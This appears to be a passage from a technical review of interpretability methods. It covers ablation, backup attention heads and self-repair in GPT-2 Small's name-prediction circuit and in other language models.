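The procedure may also make the numbers of AND and OR connections look more equal than they are. If noising finds many more connections than denoising, the surplus will include adders that the method mislabels as AND. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits at about the same size. But if the circuits are exactly the same size, the number of connections found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising.

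### Does ablation lose redundant causes systematically?

Mueller argued in 2024 that redundancy is common in trained language models, since researchers can remove many of a model's weights, or train a smaller model to imitate it, with little loss of performance. Testing one component at a time will therefore reveal fewer causes than researchers expect, and they can't tell how many they missed or what kind.

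The evidence about pruning only partly supports this. It shows that a network can work without some of its parts, but those parts may be unrelated to the behaviour under study.

One of the two objections Mueller answers is that missing a few causes is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. He replies that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, the results will be biased against the more redundant kinds. This is a good reason not to assume that the losses are harmless, though Mueller doesn't measure which kinds of features go missing.

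The other objection is that effects in neural networks come in degrees, so even a redundant cause should have some measurable effect. Mueller replies with two points from the first section: the effect can be tiny when a later neuron saturates, and researchers ignore effects below a cut-off anyway.

Chen and colleagues' later results fit Mueller's concession that causes in these models usually have additive effects, because the adders in their circuits contributed the most to the output. The OR connections they found are evidence of overdetermination, which Mueller had not yet seen confirmed in a large language model. But their results come from GPT-2 Small, which is small by current standards, and their method can mislabel some adders as OR.

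Varying the inputs is one way to find redundant causes without ablating them together. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both raise the activation of a third that predicts country names. If every prompt contains both kinds of term, the first two neurons can look redundant. A prompt with only geographical terms leaves the political neuron off, so ablating the geographical neuron has a clear effect. Varying the inputs can't separate two components that respond to exactly the same inputs.

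### When ablation finds the primary cause

As the first section noted, Mueller's claim that simple ablation finds the primary cause in preemption holds only if the backup compensates incompletely. Suppose that the backup in our gate replaces only a fraction f of A₁'s contribution:

A₂ = f × X × (1 − A₁), B = A₁ + A₂

Noising A₁ now lowers B by 1 − f, so a researcher finds A₁ only if 1 − f is above the cut-off. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a value of about 0.7 for f from McGrath and colleagues' experiments, which leaves a drop of about 0.3, usually large enough to notice. But compensation can be more complete. Gong and colleagues report that ablating three important heads in GPT-2 Small changes a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, because other heads take over. They conclude that compensation can hide the primary component as well as the backup.

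A researcher can avoid the problem by patching only the connection from A₁ to B, a technique called *path patching*. A₂ still receives A₁'s original value, so it stays off and B falls to 0. This holds A₂ at its actual value, as the Halpern-Pearl definition allows. ACDC also works on individual connections, so it would keep A₁'s connection to B and delete A₂'s. So Mueller's description is right for this kind of intervention, even when the backup compensates completely.

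### The cost of testing combinations

In principle, we could find every redundant group by ablating all combinations of components. GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, has only 144 attention heads, but the number of combinations grows quickly:

| Heads ablated together | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 10,296 |
| 3 | 487,344 |
| 4 | 17,178,876 |
| Any number | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

Assuming a thousand runs per second, testing all pairs of heads on one prompt would take about ten seconds, all triples about eight minutes, and all groups of four nearly five hours. A reliable result needs many prompts, and larger models have far more heads.

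Faster searches provide less information. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes one that goes through the components repeatedly, deleting any the circuit can do without, until no single component can be removed. It also describes a binary search, which tests large blocks of an ordered list and would need only about eight tests for 144 heads. Both stop once they have a working circuit, so neither looks for the other branch of an OR gate.

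No analysis of single ablations can fully replace joint ablation, because some mechanisms leave no trace in them. When its inputs are 0 or 1, the OR gate is equivalent to

B = 1 − (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂).

The product is 0 whenever either input keeps its original value of 1. Noising one input at a time therefore can't distinguish an OR gate from a unit that always outputs 1.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much can stay hidden in this way. They consider networks in which components affect one another linearly and the output is a polynomial of degree 3 or less in the components' values. With two components, the polynomial has 10 coefficients, and patching one component at a time gives only 7 independent constraints, leaving 30.0% of the degrees of freedom undetermined. With five components, there are 56 coefficients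 and 16 constraints, leaving 71.4% undetermined. Testing every combination of four values per component would determine all the coefficients, but would take 1,024 runs for five components.

The results were less extreme in trained models. In 185 runs on pairs of attention outputs in GPT-2 Small and two newer Qwen models, single patches always detected at least some of this kind of interaction. But in 171 of those runs, the mean square of the interaction that Kadu and colleagues predicted was more than ten times as large under joint patching as under single patching.

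The search takes far fewer runs if researchers already know part of the group. Gong and colleagues ablate a known set and measure how much this increases the effect of ablating each remaining component. They prove that the change in effect equals the sum of all the component's interactions with the set, including those among three or more components, so researchers don't need to test each subset. With 3 known heads and 141 candidates, this takes 284 runs per input, two for reference and two for each candidate.

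Denoising can supply the known set. In both the OR gate and the backup gate, it finds A₁, and once we ablate A₁, ablating A₂ lowers B from 1 to 0. The method can still fail if A₁ has two backups, each able to replace it completely. Both activate when we ablate A₁, so ablating only one of them does not change B.

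## Choosing a name in GPT-2: attention heads with backups

The backup gate was an invented example with two inputs. Researchers found a real case of the same kind in GPT-2 Small, among the attention heads that help the model continue prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. For *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the other name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

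A simple procedure solves the task: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads, out of the model's 144, that roughly follows this procedure. They sorted the heads into seven classes:

- *Duplicate token heads* detect that "John" has appeared before.
- *Previous token heads* and *induction heads* detect the same repetition by another route.
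- *S-inhibition heads* (S for "subject") use that signal to turn later heads' attention away from "John".
- *Name movers* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- *Negative name movers* attend to names in the same way but lower their scores.
- *Backup name movers* take over the copying when the name movers are ablated.

The three name movers are L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0 (L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero). To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, passed the same test when Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of their output. They speculated that these heads make the model's prediction less confident,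 which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over altered prompts from the same template. These prompts used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". An average over the original prompts would have kept the information that one name is repeated, which the circuit needs.

### Ablating all three name movers

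Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching from each head straight to the output, which measures the head's direct effect. Most classes in the circuit contained several heads that did similar work, so the researchers ablated all three name movers together to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated the path patching with the name movers ablated. Heads whose positive effects had been small were now the main contributors. The negative name movers lowered the right name's score less than before, and L10H7 now raised it.

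Wang and colleagues classified eight of the newly important heads as backup name movers. These were the heads outside the other classes whose direct effect after the ablation exceeded 2%, a cut-off they described as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its score.

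They suggested, but did not test, that dropout might explain the compensation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which could favour networks that still work when parts are missing.

The MLPs show a similar pattern. Ablating any one of them except the first does little harm, but ablating all the later ones together reduces the logit difference to −1.1, so the model prefers the wrong name.

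### A test for missing parts

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour without including the backups. Wang and colleagues measured how faithful their 26-head circuit was by ablating everything outside it and comparing the logit difference with the full model's. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46, or 13%, lower. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backups and no negative name movers, was slightly more faithful by this measure, differing from the full model by 0.1.

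Wang and colleagues therefore added a *completeness* criterion. Let F(X) be the average logit difference when only the heads in X keep their normal outputs, let M be all the heads, and let C be the circuit. For every subset K of C, the incompleteness score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. The circuit should match the model even after we ablate the same heads in both.

Suppose a circuit for an OR gate includes A₁ but omits A₂. With nothing ablated, the circuit and the network both output 1. When the ablated set K contains A₁, the circuit outputs 0 but the network still outputs 1, which reveals the omission. The same comparison shows that the 13-head circuit is incomplete, because it performs much worse than the full model when the name movers are removed from both.

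A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Their full circuit did well when K was a random subset or a whole class of heads. They then built K one head at a time to maximize the incompleteness score, which reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit failed the completeness test. One of the high-scoring sets contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because such sets mix several classes, Wang and colleagues could not tell which parts were missing from the circuit.

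A circuit that included every head would be complete, so they also required that, for each head in the circuit, there be some set of other heads such that, once those are ablated, removing the head affects performance. This resembles the early versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition, under which a vote in an 11–0 election is a cause because the result would depend on it if enough other votes changed.

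For most of the backups, the other heads to ablate include the name movers. With the three name movers ablated, the circuit's logit difference is 2.11. Ablating six backups one after another lowers it to 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95 and finally 0.81. Ablating L11H2, the head that favours the first "John", causes the largest drop, 0.42.

### Conditional co-ablation

A search through subsets is slow and can produce sets that are hard to interpret. Gong and colleagues instead use the method from the last section, which they call conditional co-ablation, with the three name movers as the known group. A head's score is

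size of its ablation effect with the group ablated − size of its ablation effect in the intact model.

"Size" here refers to the effect on the whole output, not just on the two names. Ablating a head changes the logits of about 50,000 tokens. Gong and colleagues take the variance of those changes, weighting each token by the probability the intact model gives it, and average the result over prompts. This calculation doesn't require the right answer. A change that is the same for every token adds nothing to the variance, which is appropriate because such a change doesn't affect the model's probabilities.

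Their proof that a dormant backup can look irrelevant uses a small example. Let q be 1 when the primary group is present and 0 when it is ablated. Two other components, b and n, both have an activation of 1, and the output is

q + (1 − q) × b.

In the intact model, q is 1, so the output stays at 1 when we ablate b, and the gradient with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. Ablating n also has no effect, and its gradient is also 0, because n does not appear in the equation. Any score based only on a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect is therefore the same for b and n. Once we ablate the primary group, the output equals b, so ablating b lowers it from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

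This expression equals 1 − (1 − q)(1 − b), the formula for an OR gate. b is fully active throughout, although Gong and colleagues call it dormant, and the primary group only makes its activation redundant. The proof therefore applies to overdetermination as well as preemption, and we can't tell from a high score which of the two we have found.

To test the method, they ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked how high the eight known backups ranked. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5.

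| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with matched wrong groups | about 0.40 |

For the wrong groups, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, how much they damaged task performance and how far they shifted the output. These groups did not reveal the backups, so the method does not just detect heads that react to any disturbance of that size.

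When only 8 of 141 heads count as correct, a ranking can have an AUC of 0.941 and still place many other heads near the top. The top eight heads in this ranking include four of the known backups, and the top twenty include about six. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be backups that Wang and colleagues left out. Gong and colleagues measured the gap between how a circuit without backups and the full model responded to losing the name movers. Adding the top eight heads to the circuit reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.24. The gap was 0.30 with the eight known backups and 0.50 with eight random heads.

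The test also favours the method, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by ablating the same three name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set using only the intact model. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy names, but contribute little to the output. Conditional co-ablation recovers these heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

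The real backups are still partly visible in the intact model. They attend from the end of the prompt to the correct name about six times as strongly as other heads do, and ranking heads by that attention identifies the backups with an AUC of 0.96 without any ablation. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only scores based on activations, gradients and individual ablation effects. But conditional co-ablation is more useful when nobody knows what the backups should look like, because someone who already knows how name movers behave can find their backups without it.

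The evidence beyond these eight heads is weaker. In GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues also compared the scores with direct measurements of how much each head compensates, for four groups of ablated heads. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they ablated four induction heads together with ten heads chosen by the method. In all eight, this did more damage than ablating the same four with ten random heads, but in only five did it do more damage than ablating them with the next ten induction heads.

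### Freezing the backups

In Gong and colleagues' experiment, ablating the three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, and ablating the eight backups alone lowers it by 0.30. Ablating all eleven heads together lowers it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects (0.67).

Gong and colleagues also ablated the name movers while freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model. This is the Halpern-Pearl test, with the name movers as the candidate cause X and the backups as the variables W held at their actual values. Freezing the backups is like keeping the emergency light off after switching off lamp A.

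| Intervention | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2.57 |
| Ablate the name movers | 2.29 |
| Ablate the name movers, freeze the backups | 1.72 |
| Ablate the name movers and the backups | 1.27 |

Freezing the backups raises the loss from ablating the name movers by 0.57, from 0.28 to 0.85. Freezing eight random heads instead raises it by 0.27, though this result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

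The last two rows separate two kinds of redundancy. Once the name movers are gone, ablating the backups causes a further drop of 1.02. Of this, 0.57 comes from how the backups respond to the first ablation, and 0.45 comes from output they were already producing before it.

The Halpern-Pearl definition needs a yes-or-no outcome, so whether the name movers count as a cause depends on which outcome we choose. If the outcome is a logit difference of at least 2, the name movers fail the but-for test but pass once we freeze the backups. If the outcome is only that "Mary" scores higher than "John", they fail both tests, because removing them with the backups frozen still leaves a difference of 1.72, which is above 0. These figures are also averages over many prompts, whereas the definition applies to one event at a time.

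The definition allows us to freeze other heads too, and this matters because the eight backups do only about half of the compensating. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups' contribution rises by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.16. The other heads include the negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues had already seen change. Of the three group interactions tested in *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026), the one between the name movers and the negative name movers improved predictions of joint ablations the most.

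Part of the explanation is *copy suppression*, in which a head lowers the score of a token that the model is already predicting. With the name movers removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly before such a head acts, so the head suppresses "Mary" less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traces the study of self-repair to the backup behaviour on this task.

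The backups also respond gradually rather than simply switching on or off. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output by a quarter, a half, three quarters and then all of it, the average effect of ablating one backup rose from 0.047 with no reduction to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

### Large effects that nearly cancel

Ablating one head at a time can badly misrank the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head in the circuit on 1,000 prompts, each paired with a three-name prompt. Denoising measures a head's pure indirect effect, and noising measures that effect plus the interaction effect.

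| Head | Class | Pure indirect effect | Interaction effect | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
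| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of any head, but nearly all of it disappears when the rest of the model also receives the original prompt. L9H6, a more extreme case, has the second-largest pure effect, yet ablating it improves the model's performance, so noising ranks it 142nd of 144. In earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues, ablating L9H6 when the other two name movers were already ablated also raised their circuit's logit difference, from 1.91 to 2.11.

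The S-inhibition and induction heads show the opposite pattern, as the inputs to an AND gate would. They work in series, so restoring one has little effect while the others still receive a prompt with no repeated name. Each of these eight heads therefore has a smaller effect under denoising than under noising, which ranks L8H6 and L5H5 first and second. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested all 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head. In every pair, ablating either head made the other matter less.

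These results depend on the altered prompt. When that prompt swaps the two names instead of introducing three new ones, noising and denoising rank the heads much more similarly, with a correlation of 0.919 instead of 0.509. But the swapped prompt still repeats a name, so it leaves much of the induction heads' information intact, and all four drop out of the top 26 under noising.

Interactions also affect ablations of the whole circuit. Ablating its 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating the circuit alone also caused the larger drop on 860 of the 1,000 individual prompts. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is ablated, they push the output toward the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

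When every head takes its output from a three-name prompt, no head carries information about Mary or John, so the logit difference should be near zero. The loss of 3.68 is consistent with this, since Wang and colleagues found an intact average of 3.56 with the same kind of prompt. Ablating only the circuit leaves the other heads responding to the original names, which can push the logit difference below zero. The loss from ablating a circuit therefore can't be read as its share of the behaviour, which here would be 129%.

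### Which heads are backups?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether each backup matters more after the name movers are gone. For several of them, the answer was no.

| Head | How Wang and colleagues describe it | Effect of ablating it alone | Change in that effect with name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | +0.017 |
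| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| L10H2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| L11H9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | Attends to the second "John" | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| L11H2 | Favours the first "John" | −0.359 | +0.596 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers barely change. L10H2 resembles name movers less, but its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 goes from hurting the model's performance to helping it, which fits the large drop Wang and colleagues saw when they ablated L11H2 after the name movers.

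This seems to conflict with the original account, in which the backups take over from the name movers. The studies used different ablations, which might explain the conflict. A discussion of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* puts the general point as "the ablation determines the task", and lists several choices that change what an experiment measures. Three of them differ here:

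| | Wang and colleagues | Gong and colleagues | Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for the name movers' output | Average over three-name prompts | Zero | Value on one three-name prompt |
| Effect measured | Direct effect on the logit difference | Total effect on all the logits | Total effect on the logit difference |
| Test for a backup | Large effect after the ablation | Growth in effect | Growth in effect |

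The replacement value is probably not the main reason. Gong and colleagues repeated their test with zero, mean, resampled and random replacements, and the AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. But these results are for the backups as a group, so the replacement value could still make a difference for L10H10, L10H1 or L9H0 individually.

The difference between direct and total effects is a more plausible explanation. A head's total effect includes the responses of later heads. If L10H10 adds more to the score for "Mary" once the name movers are gone, and a head in layer 11 responds by suppressing "Mary" more strongly, L10H10's direct effect could grow while its total effect stays the same. The figures for L10H6 are consistent with this: its direct contribution triples in Gong and colleagues' experiment, from 0.07 to 0.21, while its total effect in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment grows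 by only about half. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also used different prompts and replacements. Measuring both effects for each head under a single ablation would show whether this explanation is right.

The original selection rule may also be responsible. Wang and colleagues chose heads that had a large direct effect after the ablation, without requiring that the effect had grown. Their 2% cut-off is about 0.07 on a logit difference of 3.56. L10H10 and L10H1 have total effects of about 0.11 with or without the name movers. If their direct effects are similarly steady, the heads could have passed the cut-off without compensating for anything.

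"Backup" should therefore describe how a head's effect depends on other heads, rather than which names it attends to or copies. A backup does little in the intact model but supports the behaviour once another component is ablated. By Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, L10H2 is a backup, while L10H10 and L10H1 are better described as minor name movers.

A head is not necessarily a backup just because its effect increases after an ablation. When the name movers are ablated, the effect of the negative name mover L10H7 goes from −1.25 to +0.27. That change of 1.52 is larger than the changes for all eight backups added together, but most of it is the loss of the negative effect L10H7 had in the intact model. L11H2 presents the same problem on a smaller scale. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent repair on this circuit comes from heads that already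 oppose the name movers before any ablation. Reporting each head's effect both before and after the ablation avoids putting all these cases under one label.

### Knowing what to ablate first

Conditional co-ablation can find backups only if the researcher already knows at least some of the components they back up. Given only one of the three name movers, Gong and colleagues' method still has an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm. Adding one to the three name movers lowers the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowers it to 0.74. Starting from the induction heads instead of the name movers gives an AUC of 0.36, which is worse than a random ranking.

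Denoising ranks the three name movers first, second and third, so it could have produced the right list here. But L10H10 comes fourth, and the ranking gives no reason to stop at three. Noising would have worked poorly, because it ranks the name movers 10th, 12th and 142nd. Denoising could also miss the primary components when a behaviour depends on heads working in series, just as it ranks three of the four induction heads outside the top 26.

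## Recalling a fact: later layers that offset an ablation

The backup heads in GPT-2 Small were studied on only one kind of prompt. The first large study of the same behaviour, by McGrath and colleagues, used a bigger model and a more ordinary task. They gave a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). For each prompt, they ablated each attention layer and each MLP in turn and recorded how the later layers changed.

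### Direct and total effect

McGrath and colleagues measured a layer's importance in two ways. Let Y be the logit of the token that the intact model ranks first.

- Total effect = Y(layer ablated) − Y(intact)
- Direct effect = Y(layer ablated, every other component held at its intact value) − Y(intact)

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, because it lets the later layers' outputs change in response. The direct effect includes only what reaches the output straight from the ablated layer. Measuring it amounts to a Halpern-Pearl test in which the set W contains every other component. Researchers can calculate the direct effect without rerunning the model by multiplying the layer's output by the final matrix, with the rescaling step held fixed. This works because components add their outputs together in the residual stream.

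One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation also deprives later layers of whatever they normally take from the ablated one. For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found the reverse. The gap between the two measures is the compensation:

compensation = total effect − direct effect.

If a layer adds 1.0 to the answer's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.3, the ablation's direct effect is −1.0, its total effect is −0.3, and the later layers have offset the other 0.7.

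### The Hydra effect

In one of McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 raise the answer's logit more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off, though they concede that the comparison is loose because the model recovers only part of what it lost. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less after the attention layer promoting that token was ablated.

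In the middle layers, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear relation between direct effect and compensation explained 92% of the variance across prompts. The 92% doesn't measure the size of the compensation, and would be 100% even if later layers restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt.

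The pattern was weaker at both ends of the network. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they mainly supply later layers with inputs. The last layers had only a direct effect, because little comes after them. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) similarly found that in models that make predictions from tables of data, later layers made up for a skipped middle or late layer, but not for a skipped early one.

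Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation that Wang and colleagues had suggested for the backups in GPT-2.

### Taking over and cancelling less

The Hydra effect and the change in the MLPs both shrink the total effect, but they are different mechanisms. McGrath and colleagues separate them with a toy model in which an input u sets a component x = u, and the output is

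y = x + f.

The later component f can keep y constant in either of two ways:

| | Equation for f | y, intact | y, with x set to 0 | y, with x set to 0 and f held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 0 if x = u, otherwise u | u | u | 0 |
| Erasure | −x | 0 | 0 | −u |

In self-repair, f does nothing until x is removed, then supplies the value x had supplied. In erasure, f cancels x until x is removed. In both rows, the total effect of x is 0 and its direct effect is −u, so comparing the two effects shows that compensation occurred but doesn't distinguish self-repair from erasure.

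Erasure in a real network is usually partial. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit and the rest of the network adds 2.0. In one version of the network, a later backup adds 0.7 if the head is missing. In another, a later eraser subtracts 0.7 if the head is present.

| Intervention | Logit with a backup | Logit with an eraser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Ablate the head | 2.7 | 2.0 |
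| Ablate the head, freeze the later component | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Ablate the later component | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Ablate both | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In both networks, ablating the head lowers the answer's score by 0.3, or by 1.0 if the later component is frozen. The networks differ in the last two rows. Ablating the eraser alone raises the score, while ablating the backup alone has no effect. Ablating the head and the later component together lowers the score by 1.0 with a backup but by only 0.3 with an eraser.

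The backup is a case of preemption, so ablating only the head understates what the head contributed and misses the backup. An eraser counteracts the head and does so less when the head is ablated, but that does not make it a second sufficient cause. With an eraser, the small effect of the ablation accurately reflects the network's net gain from the head, which was 0.3, but understates the head's own contribution, which was 1.0.

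The most regular result in the Chinchilla study came mainly from MLPs that suppressed the model's answer less after an ablation. By layer 22, McGrath and colleagues could predict the compensation better from the MLPs than from the attention layers, and at layer 23 this reduced suppression accounted for nearly all of it.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and 1,209 prompts about facts are a narrow sample. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads on text from the Pile, a large training dataset. They tested GPT-2 Small and Medium, three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, and Llama-7B, mostly on a million tokens each. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its output on unrelated text, then measured the logit of the correct next token. Most heads matter on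 few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2% where a head's direct effect was largest.

Later components compensated for many heads in the later layers of all these models. On average the compensation was incomplete, so ablation still had a noticeable effect. The amount of compensation also varied greatly from token to token. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the head's direct effect on a token barely predicted the effect of ablating it. On some tokens the later components restored more than the head had contributed, so the ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear mechanism, and identified two that contribute to it.

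One of them involves no component that takes over or cancels anything. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by a number S that measures its size. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. S then falls to a new value S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes,

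change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is −0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the tokens with resampled ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, in the last attention layer, zero ablation could even raise the correct token's logit, although only LayerNorm could still respond to the ablation.

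Across many layers, Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. The figure is a share of that effect, though they sometimes describe it as a share of the total repair. It is also rough, because the raw ratios were so extreme that Rushing and Nanda counted every value below 0% as 0% and every value above 100% as 100%. They note that an average of 30% could mean that LayerNorm restores more than the head's full effect in 30% of cases and little in the others.

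Their other mechanism is *anti-erasure*, in which a neuron that had been lowering the correct token's logit lowers it less after the ablation. When they ablated a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most usually behaved this way. A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, yet in more than 40% of the cases they examined, a single neuron restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. Different neurons compensate on different prompts, however. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens. These few neurons are only part of the explanation, because many others also shifted slightly in both directions.

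### A head that suppresses copies

The best understood brake is L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, one of the negative name movers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe how it works on the prompt "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components predict that the next token will be "love", copying a word that is already in the text.
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
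3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct "war" more likely.

They tested this account on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. When they removed everything L10H7 does except steps 2 and 3, those two steps reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. They also found from the head's weights that, for 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that L10H7 suppresses most.

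On the name task, this is why L10H7 suppresses "Mary" less once the name movers are ablated. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative name movers account for 39% of the self-repair that follows.

Much of the rest comes from backup heads. When the name movers copy a name, the backups attend to it less, whereas the negative heads attend to it more. The backups also seem to respond to a different signal than the negative heads do. McDougall and colleagues took the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the name's logit and removed it from the later heads' input. Most of the backups hardly changed, so something else in that output must suppress them.

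*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the same two reactions in Pythia-410M. As the researchers ablated, one after another, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, copy suppression fell almost to zero and the backups contributed more. The researchers then left those ten heads in place but removed their direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads. Copy suppression still weakened, but the backups did not contribute more.

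The negative heads L10H7 and L11H10 both act as brakes on the name movers, but L10H7 also preempts L11H10, which serves as its backup. Once L10H7 has suppressed a token, the model no longer predicts that token strongly, so L11H10 has less to suppress. If we ablate L10H7, L11H10 often suppresses the token instead.

### Counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have a single mechanism, and that brakes like these explain it in general. On their account, other components were already opposing the ablated one, and the ablation removes what they were opposing rather than switching anything on. The researchers point out that a single ablation can't settle this because it compares only two states of the component, so they varied the strength of the intervention.

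They gave four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) statements to judge true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact, and they kept the pairs that a model judged correctly on both sides, between 478 and 598 per model. In each model they found one or two neurons, the *core*, that carried more than half of the verdict. They then set the core to a mixture of its values on the two statements:

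core = (1 + λ)/2 × value on this statement + (1 − λ)/2 × value on its partner.

At λ = 1 the core is unchanged. At λ = 0 it is halfway between the two statements and favours neither verdict. At λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite verdict.

At each setting they measured 81 *directions* downstream of the core. A direction is a fixed pattern that a neuron, or part of a head or MLP, adds to the residual stream in varying amounts. To measure its contribution, they replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement and recorded how far the right verdict's lead over the wrong one fell. A positive contribution supports the verdict and a negative one opposes it. They propose that the contribution of direction r is

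E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r × λ,

where own_r is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and the slope γ_r is how much its contribution depends on the core. They call a direction with a negative slope a *counterweight* and one with a positive slope a *relay*.

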